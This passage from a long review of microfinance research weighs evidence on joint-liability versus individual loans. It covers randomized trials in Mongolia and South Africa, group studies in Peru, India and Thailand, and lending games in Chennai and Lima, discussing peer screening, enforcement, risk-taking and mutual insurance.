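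After 18 months, Attanasio and colleagues compared all the women who had signed up, whether or not they had borrowed.

| Compared with villages without loans | Joint-liability loans | Individual loans |
|---|---|---|
| Woman owns a business (percentage points) | +10 (6) | −2 (6) |
| Household food consumption (per cent) | +17 (7) | +2 (7) |

Among less-educated women, joint-liability loans raised business ownership by 29 points (14). Household food consumption rose by about 19 dollars a month, much of it fruit, vegetables and dairy products. *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015), the final version of the study, again reports that joint-liability loans increased women's businesses and food consumption but not household income or total working hours. It found no significant effect of individual loans on poverty. Repayment rates did not differ between the two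 types of loan.

Finding an effect for one contract but not the other does not establish that the contracts differ. The gap in business ownership is about 12 percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of about 6, so chance could account for much of it. Women in the joint-liability villages had also received more loans by the second survey, an average of 0.99 compared with 0.57 in the individual-loan villages, and the first loans had reached their villages about two months earlier. Some of the gain in food consumption may come from this additional and earlier credit rather than from the guarantee.

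Attanasio and colleagues suggest that partners stopped one another from spending the money on things other than a business. However, women under both contracts reported using their first loans in much the same way, with about two-thirds putting them mainly into a business. A later analysis of the same villages emphasises risk-sharing between partners instead.

The equal repayment rates are even harder to interpret. XacBank took collateral from individual borrowers where it could, and 91 per cent of their loans had some, worth close to 90 per cent of the loan on average. The groups mainly offered their joint savings. A group's leader collected the instalments every month and handed them to the loan officer, while individual borrowers, according to Giné and Karlan, repaid at the branch. Neither contract involved the public weekly meetings that Green Bank kept in both of its trials. The researchers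 who ran the XacBank trial write in a later VoxDev article, *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers*, that the comparison kept other product features constant, but that is hard to reconcile with the difference in collateral.

If the individual borrowers repaid to avoid losing their belongings, then joint liability plus savings worth a fifth of the loan worked about as well in the trial as nearly full collateral. That would support joint liability for women who own little. It would not mean that a bank could drop the guarantee without replacing it, which is what Green Bank tested.

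Two smaller problems affect the survey results. The share of women the researchers lost touch with was about 7 percentage points higher in the individual-loan villages than in the villages without loans, largely because the second survey fell in the wedding season in two of the individual-loan villages. The results held when Attanasio and colleagues left those two villages out. The trial's public registry entry, *The Impacts of Microfinance* by Attanasio (2014), was made more than four years after the second survey, so it can't be used to confirm that the researchers chose their main outcomes in advance. This matters more for the findings on subgroups, such as less-educated women, than for the overall comparison.

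### Switches without a lottery

The evidence that most favours joint liability on repayment comes from lenders that changed contracts for their own reasons. Carpena, Cole, Shapiro and Zia, in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (2012), studied an Indian lender that moved from individual to joint liability, the reverse of Green Bank's change on Leyte. Borrowers missed fewer payments after the change.

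Giné and Karlan point out that the Indian lender also changed the interest rate, instalment size and payment method, any of which could affect repayment on its own. In the running example, a borrower liable only for herself chooses the safe project when she owes 124 and the risky one when she owes 126, so even a small change in what she owes can alter how often she repays. A switch in Pakistan also favoured joint liability, but that lender did not assign contracts at random either, so other changes made at the same time could explain the improvement. Nobody seems to have run a randomized comparison of the two contracts since 2020 that could settle the matter.

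The Indian and Philippine results could both be right. The women on Leyte had been screened by partners who would have to repay their loans if they defaulted, so the guarantee may have added little once they had joined. The Indian lender imposed joint liability on a programme that had admitted its borrowers without such screening. Those borrowers may have included more careless or unwilling payers for partners to discipline.

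## Do the gains come from choosing people or from pressing them to pay?

If screening by partners explains why removing the guarantee made so little difference on Leyte, people must be good at judging who will repay. A lender in South Africa ran a trial that let researchers measure separately how well people choose borrowers and how well they influence them afterwards.

### A bonus for vouching

Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, worked with Opportunity Finance South Africa, which lent to people with steady salaried jobs in KwaZulu-Natal. Its loans averaged about 3,500 rand (400 dollars) over ten months, at roughly 4 per cent interest a month, and borrowers were liable only for their own loans. Between February 2008 and July 2009 the company gave each of 4,408 newly approved borrowers one referral card to pass to a friend. A friend who brought in the card and got a loan received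 40 rand. The referrer could earn 100 rand, about 2 per cent of a typical referrer's monthly income.

This is close to a direct test of vouching, because referrers put someone forward and could gain if that person did well. Unlike members of a joint-liability group, referrers owed nothing if the friend defaulted, and the friend did not vouch for them in return, so nobody had to guess whether a partner would pay.

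The company promised half the referrers the bonus if it approved the friend's loan, and the other half the bonus if the friend repaid on time. Only the second group had a reason to look beyond the company's own checks for a friend who would repay. After approving a friend's loan, the company phoned the referrer. It told half of the first group that they could earn another 100 rand if the friend repaid, and half of the second group that they would get the bonus immediately, whether or not the friend repaid. It simply reminded the other referrers of their original terms. Nobody expected these changes, so the call could affect how referrers treated their friends but not whom they had chosen.

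| Bonus promised when choosing a friend | Bonus for repayment during the loan? | Friend charged for paying late | Money owing on the due date | Loan written off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | No | 38.9% | 20.6% | 15.5% |
| For repayment | No | 51.8% | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| For approval | Yes | 25.8% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| For repayment | Yes | 27.2% | 15.2% | 9.2% |

To isolate peer selection, Bryan and colleagues compared the two groups of referrers who had no bonus for repayment during the loan. Neither group had a financial reason to press the friend to repay, so any difference in repayment should come from whom they had chosen. To isolate peer enforcement, they compared referrers who had received the same promise when they chose a friend but had different bonuses during the loan.

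### A large effect after the loan and none before it

Among referrers who had chosen a friend for an approval bonus, a later bonus for repayment cut the share of loans not fully repaid by the due date from 20.6 to 9.5 per cent. Combining all four groups, Bryan and colleagues estimated that the repayment bonus during the loan reduced that share by 9.4 percentage points (standard error 4.9), write-offs by 10.2 points (4.2) and penalties for late payment by 18.8 points (6.1). *Testing for Peer Screening and Enforcement in Microlending*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, accordingly gives the fall in default as 9 to 19 points.

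Referrers could not have achieved this improvement just by passing on the bonus. They received it only after the friend had repaid, and the improvement was worth about 500 rand on the average loan, five times the bonus. In an earlier trial with a similar South African lender, borrowers who expected an interest rate 3.85 percentage points lower on their next loan were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to repay on time. Bryan and colleagues estimate from this that a lender rewarding borrowers directly would have to charge almost no interest on the next loan to get a similar effect.

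Bryan and colleagues use "enforcement" for anything a referrer might do once the friend has the loan, including watching, pressing, helping and lending money for an instalment. The trial therefore shows that people can influence a friend's repayment, but not that they did it by pressure. Bryan and colleagues also draw no conclusion about whether borrowers were better off, because the pressure may have been excessive.

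Promising a bonus for repayment before referrers chose a friend had no detectable benefit. In the combined estimate, friends chosen under that promise were 3.9 percentage points more likely to owe money on the due date (4.7) and 4.0 points more likely to have the loan written off (4.1). Both estimates are the opposite of what better peer selection would produce, but neither is distinguishable from zero.

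This is weak evidence against peer selection because the sample was small. Nine in ten referrers never used their card, and the 430 friends who applied produced only 245 loans. In the comparison that isolates selection, the standard error on the share of loans with money owing was 7.9 points. By the usual rule of thumb, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 22 points, which is more than the whole default rate of 20.6 per cent. Combining the groups lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 13 points, so the trial could still have missed a selection effect that prevented a quarter of the defaults.

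Bryan and colleagues nevertheless think that referrers tried to choose well. When the bonus depended on the friend repaying, referrers chose a smaller share of relatives and a larger share of co-workers and people from their church. The published estimates imply that relatives made up about 32 per cent of referrals under the approval bonus and 22 per cent under the repayment bonus. Co-workers are probably harder to approach than family, so referrers seem to have made some effort, yet repayment did not improve. Bryan and colleagues infer that referrers had no useful information that the lender lacked. They warn that this depends on strong assumptions, and a bonus of 100 rand may have been too small to make referrers approach the most reliable person they knew.

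The lender was also unusually well informed, since it used credit bureaus and required every borrower to have a documented job. It approved about 55 per cent of applicants with a card, compared with 23 per cent of those without one. Referrers may have known who was creditworthy, or they may have had friends with credit scores like their own. Either way, the trial measured only what referrers knew beyond what the lender had already learned, and only about applicants it had approved. A village lender without records might learn much more from a borrower's neighbours.

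### Friends who yield to pressure

The earliest version of the study, *You Can Pick Your Friends, But You Need to Watch Them* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2012), reported the same large effect of enforcement and "no evidence of screening". A later working paper, *Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2012, revised 2013), called the selection result an imprecise zero. It also gave more attention to a complication that matters for joint liability, which is that someone who expects to press a borrower may choose a person who responds to pressure. The economists call this selection on malleability.

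In their model, a friend repays with probability θ + σ*e*, where θ is his chance of repaying when left alone, σ is how strongly he responds to pressure, and *e* is how much effort the referrer puts into pressing him. Suppose a referrer has two friends. One repays 85 per cent of the time when left alone and 87 per cent if she chases him. The other repays 70 per cent of the time when left alone and 92 per cent if chased. If she will earn 100 rand on repayment, she should name the second friend, as long as she would accept less than 7 rand for the trouble of chasing him.

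If the lender then pays her early and she stops chasing him, he repays 70 per cent of the time. Her choice looks worse than a careless one, although it was sensible when she made it. This could explain why all eight selection estimates in the published paper pointed towards more default, but each estimate could just as well be due to chance.

Selection of this kind should also make pressure look more effective among friends chosen under the promise of a repayment bonus, but the evidence is mixed. A bonus during the loan reduced late-payment penalties by 24.6 points among those friends and by 13.2 points among the others, but it reduced the share with money owing by less among those friends (7.5 points) than among the others (11.1 points). The standard errors on the differences between the two groups are around 10 points, so malleability may matter a good deal or not at all.

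Late payment was high among friends whose referrers lost the repayment bonus, but Bryan and colleagues find little support for the idea that this was because the phone call suggested the lender no longer cared about repayment. Enforcement also had a large effect in the comparison that leaves those referrers out.

In Ghatak's theory of peer selection, women choose partners who would repay without being pressed. If peers mainly screen in this way, a lender could use joint liability for the first loan and then drop it, as Green Bank did in its phased contract. If women instead choose partners they can press, the lender cannot keep the benefits of selection after dropping joint liability, because those partners repay only while somebody has a reason to press them. If peers mainly enforce repayment, lenders will need them less as courts, credit bureaus and proof of identity improve.

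### Groups that nobody chose

Karlan's earlier study of FINCA-Peru tests whether ties between members still affect repayment when members have not chosen one another. The lender worked in Ayacucho, an Andean town of about 150,000 people. A woman who wanted a loan usually came alone and put her name on a list. When the list reached 30 names, often within a week or two, those women became a group. FINCA preferred members not to know one another, because it hoped the groups would create new friendships. Groups met at its office in the town centre, so they could include women from anywhere in town, and by chance some women had more neighbours in their group than others.

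Karlan checked that chance had determined who was grouped with whom. For women who had joined without an invitation from their own group, 22.4 per cent of their original fellow members lived within ten minutes' walk, compared with 21.1 per cent of people in other groups. The difference was not statistically significant. Women who had filled a vacancy at a member's invitation lived closer to their group than chance would explain, so he left them out of the main analysis.

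For the remaining 616 women, he measured how far they lived from the original members and how similar they were in culture. He scored each woman's culture from 0 (fully Western) to 8 (fully indigenous) based on her language, clothes and hair. Closer and more similar women repaid and saved better, even after he adjusted for living in a better neighbourhood and belonging to the majority culture.

About 20 per cent of the women in the main analysis defaulted to some degree on their first loan. FINCA always recovered its money in Ayacucho, because the defaulter's savings or those of the other members covered the loan. The study therefore shows that ties affect whether members have to pay for one another, which is what the theories of peer monitoring and enforcement are about.

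As in South Africa, the evidence does not show exactly what members did, since living close together makes it easier to check on a partner, press her to pay, or help her. Karlan found that partners more often forgave well-connected women after a default, which he takes as evidence that they could tell bad luck from bad faith, but friends may also forgive friends who do not deserve it.

The women Karlan left out provide a hint about selection. Among those who joined at a member's invitation, 16.0 per cent defaulted on their first loan, compared with 20.3 per cent of those who came alone. Members may have invited reliable people, but invited women also joined established groups where they already had a friend, which could have improved their repayment however well members chose. Karlan warns against reading much into the comparison.

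### What neighbours know

The South African result leaves open whether ordinary people know anything useful about one another's prospects. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested this with small-business owners in India. They asked owners to rank their neighbours by how much each would gain from extra capital, then gave cash grants to some owners at random. The extra money earned about 9.4 per cent a month on average, but an estimated 24 to 30 per cent a month for owners whom their neighbours had ranked in the top third.

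The grants did not have to be repaid, so nobody had a reason to press the recipients, and the result reflects knowledge alone. But people distorted their rankings when they thought the answers would affect who got the money. Hussam and colleagues found that simple measures, such as paying for accurate reports, could reduce the distortion. Joint liability also makes people pay for a false recommendation. The rankings were of which businesses would grow, though, and a borrower who could multiply her capital may not repay. In the running example, the rice husker is the better risk for a bank even though the fruit trader earns more when she succeeds.

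*Intermediated Loans* (Maitra, Mitra and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in West Bengal that compared group loans with individual loans to farmers recommended by a local trader. Traders in these villages often lend money too, so they know who repays. In 24 villages, the microlender Shree Sanchari appointed one trader and asked him to name 30 people who owned no more than 1.5 acres. A lottery then chose ten of them for a four-month loan of 2,000 rupees, with larger loans to follow if they repaid. In another 24 villages, the lender offered joint-liability loans of the same length to groups that formed themselves, saved and attended meetings twice a month.

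The trader had to leave a deposit of 50 rupees for each borrower. He earned three-quarters of the interest borrowers paid, plus a bonus of up to the value of the deposit. On a first loan repaid in full, he gained about 140 rupees, or 7 per cent of the sum lent. A partner in a joint-liability group, by contrast, could be liable for the whole debt.

After three rounds of loans, borrowers recommended by the traders had a repayment rate above 95 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the groups. The two schemes differed in so many ways that the gap cannot measure selection alone. The traders gained from repayment as well as from choosing well, so they may also have pressed the borrowers to pay. The figures are also interim, because the trial was still running. Maitra, Mitra and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2017 as *Financing Smallholder Agriculture*.

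The lottery provides better evidence about selection. Each trader recommended 30 people, but 20 of them received no loan, so he had no commission to protect by pressing those 20. Maitra and colleagues compared the interest rates these people paid to moneylenders and other informal sources with the rates paid by villagers the trader had not recommended. The recommended people paid substantially less, which suggests that lenders who knew them considered them safe. People who formed joint-liability groups also paid lower informal rates than people who did not, as Ghatak's theory would predict.

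The traders' knowledge was of limited use for reaching the poor. They tended to recommend their own customers and people in their caste or religious networks, most of whom owned between half an acre and an acre, while the groups attracted more landless households. A trader who lends also has a reason to keep his best customers to himself, so the scheme had to pay him enough to give them up.

This evidence is compatible with the South African result. An Indian moneylender knows things about a farmer that credit bureaus don't record, while a South African lender with credit scores and proof of employment has less to learn from a borrower's colleague. Peer selection therefore probably helps most where lenders have the least information.

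### Four theories and 262 Thai groups

In *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* (2006), Ahlin and Townsend worked out what four models imply about who repays, and asked which best fits the repayment records of groups that were already using joint liability. The models are by Stiglitz; Besley and Coate; Ghatak; and Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane. In the last, a guarantor who does not borrow can punish the borrower for taking risks.

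They kept the interest rate fixed, because the Thai agricultural bank they studied charged almost all borrowers with similar-sized loans the same rate. This changes some familiar predictions. In Ghatak's model, for instance, greater liability then lowers the repayment rate, because safe borrowers leave when the interest rate does not fall to compensate them.

Cooperation between partners can also reduce repayment. Suppose two women owe 80 each and lose their credit unless the bank receives both payments. Losing credit would cost the first woman 50 and the second 100. The second would pay her own debt but not both, and the first would rather default. If the second can threaten the first with a punishment equivalent to losing 40, the first pays, because defaulting would cost her 90. But if the two can bargain, the first can offer the second 25 to accept a joint default. Each then loses 75 instead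 of paying 80, and the bank gets nothing.

The table compares the predictions with the pattern in the data. A dash means Ahlin and Townsend do not use the model to predict that effect.

| What happens to repayment when... | Stiglitz | Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane | Besley and Coate | Ghatak | Thai groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| liability is heavier, at the same interest rate | Falls | Rises | – | Falls | Falls |
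| members' incomes rise and fall together | Rises | – | Falls, if sanctions are strong | Rises | Rises, weakly |
| members can make binding bargains | Rises | Falls, if punishing is cheap | Falls, if sanctions are strong | – | Mostly falls |
| the village punishes defaulters more | – | – | Rises | – | Rises |
| members can judge one another's risk | – | – | – | Rises | No clear effect |

The data come from a 1997 survey of 262 groups in 192 villages, with each leader answering for the group. About 27 per cent of the leaders said the bank had at some time raised the group's interest rate as a penalty for late payment, and Ahlin and Townsend counted those groups as having defaulted. They estimated how heavy each group's liability was from the share of members without land, since the bank could in principle seize land and members who owned some would bear more of the risk. To measure sanctions,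 they asked how often a village denied further credit or good standing to someone who defaulted.

No single theory fits all the results. In the poorer north-east, repayment was higher where villages punished defaulters, as Besley and Coate would expect. In the richer central region, the results for liability and loan size fitted Ghatak's model better. Ahlin and Townsend then divided the villages by wealth and by access to banks. Villages with little access to banks showed the north-eastern pattern on sanctions, but poor villages did not. Ahlin and Townsend suggest that borrowers' refusal to pay is the greater problem where formal institutions are weak, and that poor information about borrowers matters more in developed areas. If so, how much of the gain comes from choosing people and how much from pressing them to pay depends on the formal institutions a lender can rely on.

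The measures were crude, especially for peer selection. Leaders answered two yes-or-no questions about whether members knew the quality of one another's work and whether the group had turned anyone away. Nearly every leader gave the same answer to one of the questions, so the lack of a clear result is little evidence for or against Ghatak's theory. In a companion study of the same villages, Ahlin and Townsend did find strong evidence of adverse selection in who chose group loans.

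The findings are also correlations in groups that chose their own members. Landless members may differ from others in ways that affect repayment, and the survey compared a group's circumstances in 1997 with its repayment record over its whole life, typically about ten years. Ahlin and Townsend ran several checks for these problems. For instance, when they excluded groups where a member had repaid for another, groups that shared labour or supplies with unrelated members were still more likely to have defaulted.

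That result seems to conflict with Karlan's finding that closer ties improved repayment. But FINCA's members were mostly strangers to begin with, while nearly 60 per cent of the members of an average Thai group had a close relative in it. Ahlin and Townsend suggest that ties may improve repayment when there are few of them and reduce it when there are many, perhaps because relatives are reluctant to punish one another. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of ties from few to many.

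They also point out that harsh sanctions can make a woman pay when both partners would be better off if she did not, so joint liability may work best for the lender in villages where penalties are harsher than the borrowers would choose.

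## Does joint liability help or hinder risk-taking and mutual support?

Repayment rates measure how well joint liability works for the lender, but the borrower also cares whether the contract lets her business grow. Partners who will pay if she fails make it safer for her to take on an ambitious project. They also have a reason to discourage it, because they share her losses and have no claim on her gains.

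### Bold and cautious partners in Chennai

In *Contract Structure, Risk Sharing, and Investment Choice*, Fischer (2010) tested both effects with 256 clients of Mahasemam, a large microlender in the Indian city of Chennai. The women earned an average of about 55 rupees (1.22 dollars) a day. Fischer paired them at random and lent each woman a token worth 40 rupees to invest in one of eight projects. The safest paid 80 rupees for certain. The riskiest paid either 280 rupees or nothing, with equal chances, and each step up in risk raised the average return. Players who had the money then had to repay their loans. A woman who lost her credit scored nothing for the rest of that game, which had a three in four chance of continuing after each round.

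He compared five contracts:

- borrowing alone, with no gifts between partners
- individual liability, with gifts allowed
- joint liability, under which a woman could borrow again only if both partners repaid
- joint liability with a veto, under which a woman whose partner rejected her project had to take the safest one
- equal sharing, under which partners also split everything they earned, as if each owned half of the other's business

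For every contract except the first, Fischer ran one version in which partners could see everything and another with a screen between them. Partners separated by the screen could still talk, but each learned only whether the other had earned enough to repay. The table gives the average expected profit from the projects players chose, in rupees per round after repaying the loan. Fischer uses it to measure risk-taking because the riskier projects paid more on average.

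| Contract | Expected profit, screen | Expected profit, no screen | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing alone | 51.6 (one version only) | | 4.8% |
| Individual liability | 50.3 | 51.5 | 2.8% |
| Joint liability | 52.2 | 50.0 | 1.4% |
| Joint liability with a veto | 47.9 | 50.1 | 1.5% |
| Equal sharing | 52.8 | 52.5 | 0% |

The averages combine two groups that behaved differently. In a warm-up game, about 30 per cent of the women had picked the riskier lotteries. Behind the screen, joint liability raised these bold women's expected profit from 51 to 65, while the cautious majority hardly changed their choices. The bold women were relying on their partners to cover their losses without compensating them for the extra risk, which Fischer calls free-riding. They did give their partners more when they won, but winners of the riskiest projects gave no more than winners of a project that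 paid 160 or 40, which could never have cost a partner anything.

The veto cut bold women's expected profit from 65 to 50, slightly below what they chose when borrowing alone. Removing the screen also brought it down to 50 without any veto, and adding a veto then made little difference, so being seen seems to have been enough to reduce their risk-taking. The abstract's description of a sharp reduction in risk-taking and profitability under peer monitoring fits the bold women better than the average player, whose expected profit behind the screen was 8 per cent lower with the veto than without it.

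Whether the caution did harm depends on whether the risks the partners prevented were worth taking. In Stiglitz's theory of peer monitoring, and in the running example, the risky project earns less on average, so everyone benefits when a partner blocks it. Fischer reasonably made the risky choices in the game earn more on average, since people need some reward for bearing risk. A partner who shares only the losses has reason to block the risky project in either case. The game therefore shows that partners will prevent good risks as well as bad ones, but not which kind is more common among real borrowers. The published version, Fischer's *Contract structure, risk sharing and investment choice* (2013), is a little more tentative than the draft and calls free-riding and excess caution "potential inefficiencies".

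### Sharing the gains as well as the losses

Suppose a cautious woman takes the project that pays 80 for certain and her bold partner takes the one that pays 280 or nothing. The table shows what each keeps after repayment.

| | Cautious woman | Bold woman |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the safest project | 40 | 40 |
| Joint liability, one bold choice | 40 or 0 (average 20) | 240 or 0 (average 120) |
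| Equal sharing, one bold choice | 140 or 0 (average 70) | 140 or 0 (average 70) |

The bold choice raises the pair's combined average profit from 80 to 140, but under joint liability it halves the cautious woman's expected profit, so she would veto it if she could. The bold woman could win her over by promising her 50 out of any winnings, but she could later break that promise. Equal sharing makes compensation binding. Even then, a very cautious woman may prefer a certain 40 to an even chance of 140 or nothing, so the pair might settle on a less risky choice.

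In the game, there were no defaults in 388 turns under equal sharing, because partners nearly always balanced their risks so that even the worst outcome covered both loans. Behind the screen, expected profit was about 10 per cent higher than under joint liability with a veto. The advantage over plain joint liability was smaller and less certain, at 0.6 rupees behind the screen (standard error 2.6) and 2.4 without it (0.9). Fischer's simulations had predicted a gain of 10 to 20 per cent over borrowing alone, but the actual gain was 2 to 5 per cent. The women who shared equally were unlucky, with fewer than half their projects succeeding, so they took home less on average than the women under joint liability.

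Players could not slack or hide their takings, but a real contract would have to deal with both problems. Meki (2018), in *Microequity for microenterprises*, reports that the National Rural Support Programme, one of Pakistan's largest microlenders, offered clients contracts with payments that rose and fell with their profits, usually 20 per cent of monthly profit. Over time, clients and loan officers went back to fixed payments. The officers earned bonuses for repayment and gained nothing when a business did well, and working out each month's profit took a lot of effort. The most successful owners thought 20 per cent was too much. Clients were allowed to pay less in bad months, but none did, because they feared it would hurt their chances of another loan.

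Meki had also run an investment game with clients of another Pakistani lender, all business owners who wanted to expand. They chose projects with expected profits 0.40 standard deviations higher when their payments depended on results than when they owed a fixed debt. The effect was about 50 percent larger among the owners most averse to risk and loss. So sharing also appealed to borrowers in a second country, and the difficulty was in running the contract.

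Meki's players seem to have come from the wider field experiment in *Asset-based microfinance for microenterprises* (Bari, Malik and colleagues, 2021). The lender let established clients finance a business asset worth four times their previous borrowing limit through hire purchase, while a control group could take an interest-free loan. None of the Pakistani schemes had borrowers share profits with each other, which was the point of Fischer's contract.

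Group members on Leyte often did not know what business another member ran. This weakens the argument that partners might manage profit-sharing better than a bank because they know one another's earnings.

### Market traders in Lima

*Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) reports an earlier set of games with a different result on monitoring. Between July 2004 and February 2005, 493 owners and employees of stalls in Polvos Azules, a large market in Lima, played the games. In each round, a player borrowed 100 points and chose between a safe project that returned 200 and a risky one that returned 600 half the time and nothing otherwise. After repayment, the safe project left 100 points and the risky one an average of 250. Under joint liability, a successful player had to repay for a partner who failed, and players could not share their winnings.

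The researchers varied what partners knew about each other and whether players who defaulted had to sit out the rest of the game, a rule that imitates a dynamic incentive. In each table cell, the first figure is for games in which defaulters could keep playing. The second is for games in which they sat out, and it covers only players who were still borrowing.

| Contract | Risky choices | Loans repaid |
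|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 61%; 34% | 68%; 82% |
| Joint liability, anonymous partner | 63%; 49% | 88%; 94% |
| ... and players learn the partner's choice after each round | 61%; 47% | 90%; 95% |
| ... and partners sit together and talk | 68%; 58% | 87%; 91% |
| ... and players choose their own partners | 69%; 53% | 89%; 94% |

Under individual liability, the threat of sitting out greatly reduced risk-taking. Joint liability reversed part of that reduction, because a partner would usually rescue a player whose project failed. The raw difference in risk-taking between the two contracts is 15 percentage points, but it falls to 7 (standard error 2) when the researchers compare the same person's choices under different contracts. Repayment still rose under joint liability, since a pair defaults only if both projects fail.

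Much of the extra risk-taking came from the most cautious players when they had bolder partners. If a woman's partner gambles and she plays safe, she keeps 100 when the partner succeeds and nothing when the partner fails, because she then repays both loans. If she gambles too, she keeps 500, 400 or nothing. Either way, she has an even chance of ending the round with nothing, but her average return is 225 if she gambles and 50 if she plays safe. Giné and colleagues conclude that the lender's gain in repayment comes at the borrowers' expense, and mostly that of the most risk-averse.

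When players could choose partners, the most cautious tended to choose each other, as Ghatak's theory predicts. This lowered risk-taking by only about 3 points (2) in games where defaulters sat out, and not at all in the others.

Letting partners talk increased risk-taking in Lima, whereas removing the screen between them reduced it in Chennai. Partners in Chennai could always talk, and removing the screen let them see each other's choices. The closest match in Lima, telling players their partner's choice after each round, had almost no effect. Talking in Lima let a cautious player find out early that her partner meant to gamble, which gave her reason to gamble too. Partners could have avoided default entirely by agreeing to take turns, one gambling while the other played safe, but repayment was lower when they could talk.

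### How far small stakes carry over

The games let researchers observe choices that are nearly invisible in a real loan, where money moves between the business and the household and the results take months to appear. But the games were much simpler than real borrowing, and the stakes were smaller. Players in Chennai earned an average of 81 rupees a session, about a day and a half's income, including 30 rupees for turning up. Players in Lima earned about 3 to 6 dollars, while the average microloan worldwide in 2005 was 340 dollars. People usually become more cautious as the stakes rise, so the amount of risk players took is a poor guide to what they do with real loans. The differences between contracts are a better guide, since the stakes were the same under each.

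The social stakes were smaller too. Fischer matched about three-quarters of his players with women from other repayment centres, so that partners would have little chance to punish each other afterwards. This isolates the effect of the contract, but real partners live near each other and meet every week, so they can punish free-riding or return favours. Real groups therefore probably see less free-riding than the strangers in the experiment, and may see more caution. Individual choices were also inconsistent. The median player in Lima chose the risky project in 60 per cent of rounds under individual liability without exclusion, although the theory implies that she should always make the same choice.

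There is therefore good evidence that joint liability can cause free-riding and the veto. It is less clear that they explain why microfinance businesses stay small, the question Fischer set out to answer. In seven randomized trials of microcredit summarised by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, extra investment rarely raised profits, and no trial found a significant effect on average household income. If joint liability were holding businesses back, individual loans should have helped them more, but in the Mongolian trial the only gains came from joint-liability loans.

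### Partners as insurers

In Fischer's experiment, joint liability increased gifts that the contract did not require, although his theory allowed that compulsory help might crowd out the voluntary kind, because a woman who will be rescued anyway has less to fear from a quarrel. Behind the screen, successful players gave 7.1 rupees a round beyond any help with repayment under joint liability, compared with 3.2 under individual liability. Without the screen, the figures were 9.7 and 6.7, a gap that could be due to chance. Players treated the gifts rather like loans. Behind the screen, a woman who had received 20 rupees more than she had given tended to return about 5 in the next round. Net transfers were only 14 per cent of what full sharing would have required.

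*Microcredit Contracts, Risk Diversification and Loan Take-Up* (Attanasio, Augsburg and De Haas, 2019) uses mutual insurance to explain why joint loans did more than individual ones in Mongolia. In the model, a woman can choose a safe activity, such as producing for her own household, or borrow for a project that succeeds with probability *q*. If she borrows alone and her project fails, she loses her standing with the lender. If she borrows with a partner, she loses it only if both projects fail, but she must cover for the partner if only her own project succeeds.

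The 2016 working paper, *Microcredit contracts, risk diversification and loan take-up*, lists what a borrower gets in each case. Subtracting one contract from the other leaves

q(1 − q) · (K − h),

where K is the value of keeping her standing with the lender and *h* is the hardship of covering her partner's debt. A borrower gains from joint liability if future loans are worth more to her than a rescue costs. Suppose the difference is worth 50. Two women with safe projects from the running example (q = 0.9) would each gain 4.50 from guaranteeing each other, and two with risky projects (q = 0.5) would each gain 12.50. Joint liability is therefore worth more where projects are riskier, up to a one in two chance of failure. If the partners' projects tend to fail together, the gain shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ, just as the liability payment did.

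If the model is right, more people should borrow under joint liability, and risk should deter fewer of them. To test this, the economists asked women in the trial what range of returns they expected from a project, then used the answers to calculate perceived risk for each woman and village. Fewer people borrowed where perceived risk was high, but VoxDev reports that joint liability weakened or eliminated this effect. People facing higher risk also borrowed more in the joint-liability villages, without defaulting more often.

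This is the best evidence from real loans that a guarantee encourages people to take worthwhile risks, but it has weaknesses. The lottery assigned villages a type of contract but not a level of risk, so villages that seemed risky may have differed in other ways. Only 15 villages received each type of loan. The study measures borrowing directly but only infers the effect on new businesses. XacBank also usually took collateral from individual borrowers, who could lose their belongings if a risky project failed, so some of what looks like insurance by partners may be relief from collateral.

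### What the guarantee costs members

Joint liability can act as insurance, but the partners who pay for it may not do so willingly. Accounts of how partners collect from one another come mostly from fieldwork, such as Rahman's at Grameen's loan centres. Fischer cites papers by Montgomery (1996), on the social costs of peer pressure, and Woolcock (1999), on programmes that failed, as anecdotal evidence of the limits of joint liability. Such accounts show that pressure can be severe, but not how common it is or how much of it would disappear without the guarantee. In Rahman's account, for instance, bank staff also pressed the borrowers.

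There is less measured evidence, and it shows milder harm. Karlan found that defaults soured relationships at FINCA-Peru, and some women on Leyte said other members had forced them out of their centres. No randomized trial of joint liability seems to have counted quarrels, public shaming or forced sales of belongings. Repayment figures would not show them, because a loan repaid by selling cooking pots is recorded the same way as one repaid from profits.

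The groups in West Bengal included more landless households than the traders' lists did. This is the only comparison in the evidence so far, and it goes against the idea that partners would keep poor women out for fear of having to pay for them. It shows that groups can be more open than a moneylender, but not whom they turned away.

The evidence also conflicts on who would lose if lenders dropped joint liability. VoxDev warns that the trend towards individual loans may gradually exclude more risk-averse, and possibly poorer, borrowers. On Leyte, however, centres that dropped joint liability attracted more newcomers, possibly because Green Bank, unlike XacBank, did not ask for collateral in its place.

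Adding a collateral requirement to a group loan can also deter borrowers. *A little skin in the game* (2018) reports games with Tanzanian sunflower farmers who already belonged to joint-liability groups. The theory behind the games predicts that the requirement would attract farmers with good social connections and deter cautious ones with little social collateral. If so, a poor woman with few friends would do badly under either collateral or joint liability, since she has no belongings to pledge and no partners to vouch for her.

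## Why does group lending often work as well without joint liability?

A woman with friends in her group may need joint liability less, because they may help her repay even if no contract obliges them to. De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak showed in *Group lending without joint liability* (2016) that this informal help, which they call implicit joint liability, can work as well as the formal guarantee or better.

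### Covering a friend without a contract

In their model, two friends borrow under individual liability and agree to cover for each other. No court would enforce the agreement, but a woman who breaks it loses the friendship. She keeps it if

r ≤ δS,

where r is the repayment on one loan, S is what the friendship is worth over her lifetime, and δ is the value she puts on money next season compared with money today. Under joint liability, she also loses her own credit if she refuses to help, so she pays both debts if

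2r ≤ δ(V + S),

where V is the value of being able to go on borrowing. Because the bank's threat does part of the work, weaker friendships are enough. But a woman who can pay only her own loan still defaults, as in Besley and Coate's model.

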